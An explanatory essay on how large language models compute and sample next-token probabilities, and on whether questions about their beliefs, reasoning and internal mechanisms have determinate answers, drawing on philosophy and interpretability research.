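# Do questions about what language models do, and what their outputs mean, have answers?

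## What does a language model compute, and which questions about it are disputed?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and computes probabilities for how the text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers set the parameters through training, in which the network makes predictions about a huge body of text and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

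Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far ordinary talk about speakers applies to language models. Users ask why a chatbot gave the answer it did, whether it would have answered differently on another day, and whether it believes what it wrote. Some hold that most of these questions have answers, though some are hard to find. Others hold that the questions are confused, because only a list of probabilities and a random draw produce the reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, call the disputes "starkly polarized". They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about meaning, representation and belief that each side often leaves unstated. The computation itself is much less disputed.

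### How a model produces a reply

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. The model's context is all the tokens it receives at a given moment. In a chatbot, the context holds the user's message, the earlier conversation, often instructions the user never sees, and whatever the model has already written of its reply.

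The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic. An operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, so the vector at the last position depends on the whole context. The network then multiplies this last vector, entry by entry, with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds up the results to get that token's score, or logit. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, the last vector is (1.0, 0.5). A token with the stored vector (2.0, 1.0) gets a score of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, and one with the vector (−1.0, 0) gets −1.0.

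Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which the system's operator sets. Suppose the context is "The sky was" and the only candidates are "blue" with a score of 2, "grey" with 1 and "green" with 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.5$ the formula doubles every score before taking exponentials, which raises the probability of "blue" to about 0.87.

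| Temperature | "blue" (score 2) | "grey" (score 1) | "green" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable at $T = 1$ and about 7.4 times as probable at $T = 0.5$.

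The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible next tokens, given the context. Kontorovich (2025) points out in *The Shape of Math To Come* that a language model outputs this distribution, not the next word as is commonly thought, and that the chatbot built on top of the model has to pick a token. It usually does this by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures a line of length 1 cut into one piece per token, with the length of each piece equal to its token's probability. A dart thrown at random at the line selects the token whose piece it hits. At $T = 1$, the piece for "blue" runs from 0 to 0.67 and the piece for "grey" from 0.67 to 0.91, so a dart at 0.80 selects "grey". At $T = 0.5$, the piece for "blue" extends to 0.87, so the same dart selects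 "blue". Some systems remove the least probable tokens before sampling. A system can also skip sampling and always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

The chosen token then joins the context, the network computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the draw produces a special token that ends the reply. An early draw can therefore change everything after it. For example, once "grey" is in the text, the probabilities for the next token are those for a sentence about a grey sky. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. The model and its settings fix a probability for each sequence, and anyone with access to the distributions can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the sequence's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

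Chatbot users rarely know the settings. Aboulalaâ reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used a default temperature of 1.0 for programmers who use their models directly, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, documents 0.6 for its web interface. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose what temperature those products use.

### Where chance enters

The network computes the next-token distribution without randomness, so the same context, parameters and numerical conditions produce the same scores. Chance enters when a token is drawn from that distribution.

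To sample a token, computers ordinarily use a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, gives both the same seed, and checks that they sample the same forty tokens. Commercial services are harder to control, and their replies can vary even at temperature zero because of how the servers process requests.

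A standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time, so Hydari and Iqbal reject the idea that its outputs vary because it randomly follows different lines of thought and reports the result. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs between runs, but it too consists of sampled tokens. Developers can add procedures that explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them, but these run outside the network, which still computes one distribution at a time.

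After the first round of training, on trillions of words, developers train a chatbot's model further on examples of good responses to instructions and on human rankings of its replies. For mathematics and programming, they also use rewards from a program that checks whether the answer is right, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes. This further training changes the parameters and therefore the scores, so the distribution in a deployed chatbot is no longer a plain estimate of how text on the internet continues. The cycle of scoring, drawing and appending stays the same. People disagree about whether "it only predicts the next word" is still a fair description of such a system.

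### Mechanism, behaviour and meaning

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines someone asking a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. The chatbot answers "Burundi." One can ask very different questions about this exchange.

A mechanistic question is about how the system computed the reply, such as what in the context and the parameters gave "Burundi" its high score. The network may have relied on a stored association between two names that often occur together, or on something more like a map. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out.

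A behavioural question is about what the model would do in this or other circumstances, such as if the user asked the question in French, insisted that the answer was Tanzania, or asked it a thousand times. To investigate, researchers can run the model and count its answers, or read the probabilities directly.

Semantic questions are about what the reply means and whether anything believes it. One such question is whether the word "Burundi" in the chatbot's answer refers to the country, as it does when a geography teacher uses it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it does not, because a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what words mean on a given occasion, and language models have no such intentions. Other philosophers reject one premise or the other.

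Researchers have studied both behaviour and mechanism in how language models handle grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should make "are" more probable than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Comparing the two probabilities is a behavioural test, and Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on a wide range of such tests. A model could still succeed through a shallow trick that happens to work on the test sentences, so researchers have also erased the information about singular and plural from a network's internal vectors. They found that subject-verb agreement then suffers, which is evidence about mechanism that a count of correct answers alone could not provide.

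Inferring what a model's outputs mean from its behaviour is more contentious. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and ask whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. This finding about behaviour will count as evidence of belief for anyone who thinks that having a belief consists in behaving in a suitably predictable way. But those who think belief requires more, such as contact with the world the belief is about, can accept every measurement and deny that the models have beliefs.

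### Four complaints behind the word "meaningless"

People who dismiss a question about a language model as meaningless may be making any of four complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

A question about a language model may be underspecified, meaning that it has a definite answer only once a missing detail is supplied. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show that a question about a model's probabilities can be asking for several different things. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone asks what probability a model gives to heads. If the context is the start of a sentence about a toss, the probability of the token "heads" reflects how people write about coins, and people do not report tosses in proportion to how they fall. If the context asks for a best guess, a good predictor should say "heads" every time, so the probability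 of that token should be close to 1. If the context asks for the chance of heads, the correct reply contains the figure 90 per cent, and the probability of the token "heads" is mostly irrelevant. These numbers do not contradict one another, because each depends on a different context, which the original question left out. The question may also have left open whether "the model" meant the bare network or the whole chatbot with its hidden instructions.

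A different complaint is that the evidence underdetermines the answer, meaning that there may be a fact but the available evidence does not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. An observer who knows only this cannot tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The formula for token probabilities creates a similar problem, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 produce exactly the same probabilities as scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 at temperature 0.5. A user could not tell from even a million replies which scores and temperature produced them, but the company that runs the model could look them up.

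Calling an answer indeterminate makes the stronger claim that no fact settles it. Hamlet's blood group is indeterminate because Shakespeare wrote nothing that bears on it and there is no Hamlet outside the play to test. The best-known philosophical case is the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the thesis as the claim that a sentence always has alternative translations and nothing objective in the world decides which is right. More evidence can't settle an indeterminate question, because there is no fact for it to reveal. A question is determinate if the facts fix its answer, even if nobody will ever know what the answer is.

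Drawing words at random does not by itself make a system indeterminate, as the bent coin shows. Nobody can say before a toss how the coin will land, but the chance of heads is exactly 0.9, the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.35, and a thousand tosses will almost certainly bring between 870 and 930 heads. Some of these facts are surprising. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, "grey" has a probability of 0.24 in the toy model above at temperature 1, whichever word comes out. Anyone who thinks that a question about a model has no answer therefore needs a reason other than the model's randomness. Quine's argument may provide one, since it does not depend on chance and the coin example does not answer it.

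The remaining complaint is that the question misapplies a concept, as if one asked what the number seven weighs. Shanahan makes this objection to claims about what a bare network knows. On this account, someone who types the question about Rwanda is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The network might be said to "know" that "Burundi" is a likely continuation, but Shanahan considers it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network equally "knows" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", yet "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that could be known.

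Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether a complete system such as a chatbot has beliefs, and answers that a simple question-answering program has none. He calls the question meaningless when it is asked about the network alone, on the premise that, at a fundamental level, all the network does is predict sequences of words.

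## Is predicting the next word all that a language model does?

Shanahan illustrates his premise with *The Lord of the Rings*. A developer gives a model the words "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", and the model continues with "the Shire". On Shanahan's account, the developer is really asking which words are likely to come next, though the developer may think of this as a test of what the model knows about Tolkien's story. "The Shire" is a good answer to that question, just as "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer when the text is "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A human reader sees a large difference between the two answers, because one is true of the real world and the other only of a novel. Shanahan holds that this difference does not appear in what the model itself does.

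Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had already reached a similar conclusion from the training data. A language pairs forms with meanings, they argue, and the training text supplies only the forms. People in conversation also keep track of what the other person believes and wants. A model never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener, so on their view it produces text without intending to convey any particular content to an audience. Readers find the text coherent because they look for an intention behind anything fluent. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together forms of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

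Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text, and only later became a general theory of what models are. Calling models stochastic parrots also differs from claiming that they just predict words. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) observe in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that parrots mimic sounds and don't predict anything. A system that predicts words could, at least in principle, be sensitive to what they mean.

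Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, extend the argument to explanations. Suppose a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, and the model replies that the battery may be weak or the oil too thick, and that the battery is the likelier cause. A mechanic who gave this answer would have made an inference to the best explanation, which means comparing hypotheses that would account for the evidence and accepting the one that does so best. Floridi and colleagues deny that the model does this. They argue that it gives such an answer because it has absorbed many written explanations of car trouble, which often end by picking the likeliest cause. They describe models as stochastic at the core, with only the surface appearance of this kind of inference. They apply the same view to models that write out hidden reasoning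 before they answer, since that reasoning also consists of predicted tokens.

Some researchers still hold such views. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating these systems as human-like, cites Goddu and colleagues, who argue that current models have no genuine beliefs or understanding. It also cites van Rooij and Guest, who call AI systems "decoys" because psychologists may mistake success on particular tasks for human-like thought.

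### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind these claims differs from author to author, but a simple version runs as follows.

1. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing a next-token distribution and choosing a token from it.
2. This is all that it does.
3. A system that does only this does not know, reason or understand.
4. Therefore language models do not know, reason or understand, and they seem to only because they learned from text by people who do.

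The conclusion is a form of deflationism, the view that attributing mental states to language models is always a mistake. Inflationism is the view that at least some of these attributions are correct. Shanahan's position is more cautious than this deflationism. He does not argue that a system built on a language model could never be correctly described as having beliefs, and he finds reasoning harder to rule out than belief, because a logical inference is valid whatever its words refer to.

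The claim that predicting the next token is "all that it does" can mean two things. It can mean that the model produces all its text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is true and undisputed. It can also mean that no other description of the model is true, such as that it is adding two numbers or translating a sentence. The argument needs this second, much stronger claim. If a system can predict the next token by adding two numbers, the fact that it predicts tokens is no reason to deny that it adds.

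### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) named this mistake the redescription fallacy. Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in humbler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of neurons firing. Millière and Buckner allow that an argument of this form can work, but only with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of implementing the capacity.

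Some evidence of this kind comes from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to compute. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner mention results that prove limits on what the standard type of language model can compute under various constraints. The simple deflationist argument includes no comparable result about knowledge or understanding.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing. They compare training to evolution, whose "objectives" are roughly to stay alive and reproduce. Animals evolved to defend territory and form social bonds because doing so helped them do both. Likewise, training adjusts a network to predict better without specifying how. If adding helps to predict the token after "17 + 25 =", the network may learn to add.

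These comparisons show that one argument against language models reasoning is fallacious, but they don't show that the models do reason. We already knew that pianos produce harmony and that animals defend territory, whereas whether language models reason is still in dispute.

### Can a next-token predictor become something else?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber try to show more directly that the label is wrong. They start by asking why deflationists stop at next-token prediction. At a lower level the network only multiplies and adds numbers, so one could equally insist that it is "just" a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. They answer that developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens, and so gave it that function. But developers then optimise the network for answering questions and giving advice. By the same reasoning, this further optimisation should give it functions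 beyond predicting tokens.

They support this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children began to play with it, and the manufacturer added colours and made moulds for it, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer seems never to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that it is still just a water displacer. On their account, use together with redesign changes a thing's function, but use alone does not, and language models have been redesigned a great deal.

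Shanahan considered further training in 2022 and thought it changed little. He imagines a controversial politician, Boris Frump, and a model that must continue the words "Boris Frump is a". Before the further training, praise and insult might be equally likely. Afterwards the model might continue with "well-known politician", because the people who rated its answers preferred neutral ones. Shanahan says the user is now asking a slightly different question, which is which likely words the raters would also most approve of. He considers the result still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, though a slightly skewed one.

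Shanahan's description fits training on ratings for tone and politeness fairly well. It fits less well when a program rewards the model for correct answers in mathematics, because a correct solution to a new problem need not resemble anything common in human text. Shanahan also remarks that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. If so, the fact that training began with next-token prediction also gives deflationists little support.

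The Play-Doh argument also has a weakness. Play-Doh became a toy without acquiring any new mental capacity, and a model could likewise acquire the function of answering questions without understanding them. The argument is therefore a reason to reject the word "just", but it leaves open whether anything mental is going on. Lin's position shows that these two issues are separate. Lin says "just next-token predictors" is a misconception that confuses the training objective with the deployed system. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Yet Lin also denies that these systems have human-like understanding or unified beliefs.

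Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's second argument is that next-token prediction alone cannot explain why language models have different abilities. A model trained to answer questions about baseball could list pitchers of the 1970s but would be hopeless at explaining how to whisk an egg, unlike a model trained to give baking advice. Both models predict tokens, so the difference must be explained by something else as well. The three writers compare the deflationist with biologists who took a "gene's eye view" of evolution and treated genes as the only units on which selection acts. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, which disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand such cases, biologists have to consider selection on both the gene and the whole genome. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that a language model assembles sentences by prediction, but that an explanation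 must also include the network of associations it has learned among tokens.

A deflationist can accept nearly all of this. The baseball model learned from text about baseball, and that explains the difference without crediting the model with knowledge or beliefs. But the example does show that "it predicts the next token" explains very little, since it is true of good and bad models alike.

### Arguments from causal history

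*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the arguments more systematically. It starts from the ordinary practice of taking coherent conversation as evidence of a mind unless something defeats that evidence, and then examines two strategies for defeating it. One, called the etiological strategy, appeals to causal history, meaning either how developers trained the model or the mechanism that produced a particular output. Some of these arguments conclude that a mental state is superfluous because the causal history explains the behaviour without it. Others conclude that the causal history rules out the mental state because a necessary condition for it is missing. Combining the two kinds of causal history with the two conclusions gives four kinds of argument.

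| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Based on training | A model reports conscious experiences. It learned from text full of such reports, so nobody needs to suppose that it has any. | A model writes coherent text. It never learned language among speakers whose intentions it had to work out, so it cannot understand the text. |
| Based on mechanism | A model seems to assert something. Next-token prediction fully explains this, so nobody needs to suppose that it has a belief. | In a game, a model avoids moves that it has been told cause it pain. Its outputs come from matrix multiplication without a body, and only a body can feel pain. |

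Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say an argument that a mental state is superfluous must meet two conditions. The mental and non-mental explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental one must be better.

They doubt that the explanations usually compete. A neuroscientist can describe the nerve signals that led someone to reach for a glass, and most people do not conclude that the person wasn't thirsty. A deflationist who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief should therefore either draw the same conclusion about human brains or explain the difference. In training, "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. Learning to predict tokens might therefore include learning to reason,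 though a given model may not learn to.

They concede that the explanations probably do compete in one case. Training on human descriptions of experience plausibly fully explains why a model produces such descriptions, without assuming that the model experiences anything. The model would therefore be likely to make statements about its feelings whether or not it had any.

Deflationists often prefer the non-mental explanation because it is simpler. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation only when the alternatives are otherwise equally good, and that "it predicts the next token" is compatible with any output. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, a model must say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The hypothesis that a model passes because it can track what people believe predicts that it will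 also pass other tests of that ability. The next-token description doesn't predict whether it will. If a deflationist predicts that the model will fail when someone changes the details of the task, that prediction comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. The next-token description fits both hypotheses equally well.

This is a good reply to the slogan, but it is less effective against Floridi and colleagues, whose account includes a specific hypothesis. They say that a model resembles a student who has seen many worked examples, and that it may fail when a puzzle has a twist unlike any of them. Their appeal to randomness adds little, because the random draw happens after the network has computed the probabilities, and any reasoning that makes "battery" probable would take place in that computation.

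The arguments for exclusion have different problems. Bender, Gebru and colleagues assert that language models do not model the reader's state of mind. But representing what people believe and want may help a network predict what they write and please those who rate its answers. The deflationist would have to show that no such representation has formed, which is difficult. The claims about what a mental state requires are also contentious. For example, language models lack bodies, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether consciousness needs one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is impossible. That seems right, although an inflationist who says that models do represent a reader's beliefs also needs evidence. And if meaning depends on the right kind of history, as some philosophers hold, no discovery about a finished network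 could by itself show that its outputs have meaning.

### Failures on altered tasks

The other strategy, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call the robustness strategy, relies on tests. Suppose a student does well in one tutor's arithmetic exams and no better than chance in everyone else's. The tutor will begin to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Likewise, a language model with a certain capacity should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is sufficient. If it fails on one of them, people should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

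Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known case in which the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a standard test of reasoning about beliefs. In the original test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, passed the original test but often failed to account for the change. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not represent what others believe. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors on Ullman's altered tasks arose instead because the models had not inferred that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Stating this explicitly removed many of the errors.

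The second finding illustrates a reply based on the distinction between competence and performance, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what a system does on a given occasion. A tired person may get a sum wrong and still know how to add.

Their main example is the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which many language models got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and its input doesn't list the individual letters. The mistake is therefore more like being unable to see the letters than being unable to count them.

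How much a failure counts against an ability depends on how likely the failure would be if the model had the ability. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is 50 per cent confident that a model can count. A model that can count would still miscount the r's in "strawberry" 90 per cent of the time, because it does not receive the word as separate letters, and a model that can't count would do so 95 per cent of the time. A wrong answer should then lower the person's confidence only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent. If a model that can count would fail only 10 per cent of the time, and the other figures stayed the same, the wrong answer should lower it to about 10 per cent.

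Defenders could explain away any failure this way, by saying that the model has the competence but did not show it. Unless that explanation can be tested independently, it is as empty as "it just predicts the next token". The explanation of "strawberry" can be tested, since anyone can check how a model divides the word, and it predicts better answers when the letters are given as separate tokens. Pi and colleagues tested their explanation by supplying the missing information and observing the result.

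A single failure is even harder to interpret because people make similar errors. They readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers from this that people cannot reason. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The usual solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When users changed the riddle so that the mother had died instead, language models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

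Keller and Eisenmann add that anyone who infers from some failures that a model lacks an ability entirely is assuming that abilities are all-or-nothing. In one study they cite, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tests of belief tracking, which no model could have memorised. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On another set of new tests, it scored about ten percentage points below people. These results fit partial competence better than perfect competence or none.

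Success needs the same scrutiny, since a model may pass a test because the test, or something very like it, was in its training data. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who grants that models produce new text but holds that they succeed mainly by interpolation (handling cases similar to their training examples) and become unreliable beyond those cases. It is unclear how different a case must be to count as new, but experiments can test this sceptic's claim, unlike the claim that models only predict tokens.

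Floridi and colleagues write that a language model "proves nothing", meaning that it does not follow rules of inference. In 2026, AI systems found computer-checked mathematical proofs. These proofs refute limits on ability that people had inferred from describing models as next-token predictors, but they do not settle whether the models understand the mathematics.

### The same outputs from different computations

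The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which Keller and Eisenmann summarise, and his distinction helps clarify part of what the next-token description leaves out. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "It predicts the next token" belongs to the computational level, and engineers understand the hardware well. They also know every matrix multiplication in the program, but a list of these does not reveal whether a trained network answers a particular question by recalling a phrase or by working something out.

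Two systems can have the same next-token distribution but compute it differently. Suppose two programs complete sums of two-digit numbers. One stores all 8,100 sums in a table and looks up the answer. The other adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Both give the right answer a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest in the same way, so no number of sampled answers to these sums could distinguish them. Both programs predict the next token, but only the second does it by adding the numbers.

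The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine philosophers now call Blockhead. Its builders have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it, so it converses as well as a person by looking up the replies. According to Millière and Buckner, the consensus among philosophers is that Blockhead would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that we could know a model's distribution perfectly and still not know whether the model reasons.

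Language models are not literally Blockheads, because they are too small to store a table of replies. Such a table would need about 10⁹⁴ entries just to cover texts of twenty tokens, and even a model with a trillion parameters stores only 10¹² numbers. Training must therefore compress what it takes from the data, but the result can still be a mixture of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general procedures, in proportions that may vary by task.

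Someone who could examine and alter the two adding programs would soon find out which was which. Changing one entry in the table makes one sum wrong, while disabling the carrying step in the other program makes every sum wrong in which the units add up to ten or more.

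## Is there one correct account of the mechanism behind a reply?

Disabling the carrying step distinguishes the two adding programs because the investigator has only two candidates and knows where each step is in each program. With a trained language model, the investigator has no list of candidate algorithms and doesn't know what each part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have to propose both what a network computes and where. They have found that many incompatible proposals about the same network can pass the same tests.

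### How researchers test a proposed mechanism

A mechanistic explanation usually consists of a circuit and an algorithm. The circuit is a part of the network that supposedly carries out the computation. The algorithm comes with a mapping that specifies which activations (the numbers that the network's components produce as it runs) correspond to each step.

Much of this research uses the same task. Given the text "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", a good model continues with "Ann". One possible algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

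*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard intervention, activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Researchers first run the model on the original text and record its activations. They then run it on a changed text, such as one in which Ann gives the book, so that the right continuation is "Tom". Finally, they repeat the original run but replace one component's activations with those from the changed text. If "Tom" becomes the more likely continuation, that component affects the answer. A cruder intervention, ablation, overwrites a component's activations with zeros or averages.

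To test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm, researchers patch the activations thought to record one of the algorithm's steps. Suppose some neurons record that the giver was the second person mentioned. Replacing their activations with those from a text that mentions the giver first should make the model output the wrong name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

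A changed answer can show that a component affects the behaviour without showing what the component does, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song immediately, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream. Language models present a similar complication because later components can partly compensate for a disabled one.

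### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Even XOR can be computed by several algorithms. Algorithm A checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Algorithm B checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

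| Inputs | A: at least one | A: both | B: only the first | B: only the second | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms are different, even though their outputs are identical. A's intermediate values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which input was 1. B's intermediate values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In a machine built from logic gates, an engineer could tell which algorithm was running by holding an intermediate value at 0. If A's "both" value is held at 0, A gives the wrong output for (1, 1). If either of B's values is held at 0, B gives the wrong output for (1, 0) or (0, 1).

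A network could have one group of neurons that runs A, another that runs B, and a final neuron that adds their signals and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. For the inputs (0, 1), each group sends 1, so the total is 2. Deleting either group leaves a total of 1, which still gives the right output. So each group alone passes as a complete circuit for XOR. Even though we know everything about this network, "which of the two is the mechanism?" has no good answer, because the network runs both.

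Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

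In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two of them by hand, trying every set of neurons that might hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two algorithms.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers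 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The 45,543 interpretations are therefore not 45,543 different algorithms. But two different algorithms each map perfectly onto one network, which is enough to show that a perfect mapping doesn't identify one correct account.

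The experiment shows that these tests underdetermine the explanation. It would show that there is no single correct explanation only if the candidates were still tied after every relevant test, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether they would be. The researchers knew every parameter of the network, but their tests used only some of that information. The circuit-first test deletes the rest of the network, so it shows what a circuit can do alone, not what it contributes in place. Interchange interventions are stricter, but they too check only some of what the network would do. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions.

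### Circuits in real language models

A network for XOR is very different from a chatbot, and a model that has to do thousands of things may not have room for so much redundancy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative mechanisms in GPT-2 for the task with the two names. Their program searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

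It found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,000, with only 96 in common. Using either set alone, the model ranked the correct name higher every time. Cutting either set out of the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. Chen and colleagues also found a working set of only three connections, and whichever of the three they excluded, they could find another set that worked without it. They conclude that a circuit found this way is one of many valid realisations and should not be called *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, among the field's common errors, concluding that a circuit is the only one because it was the one found.

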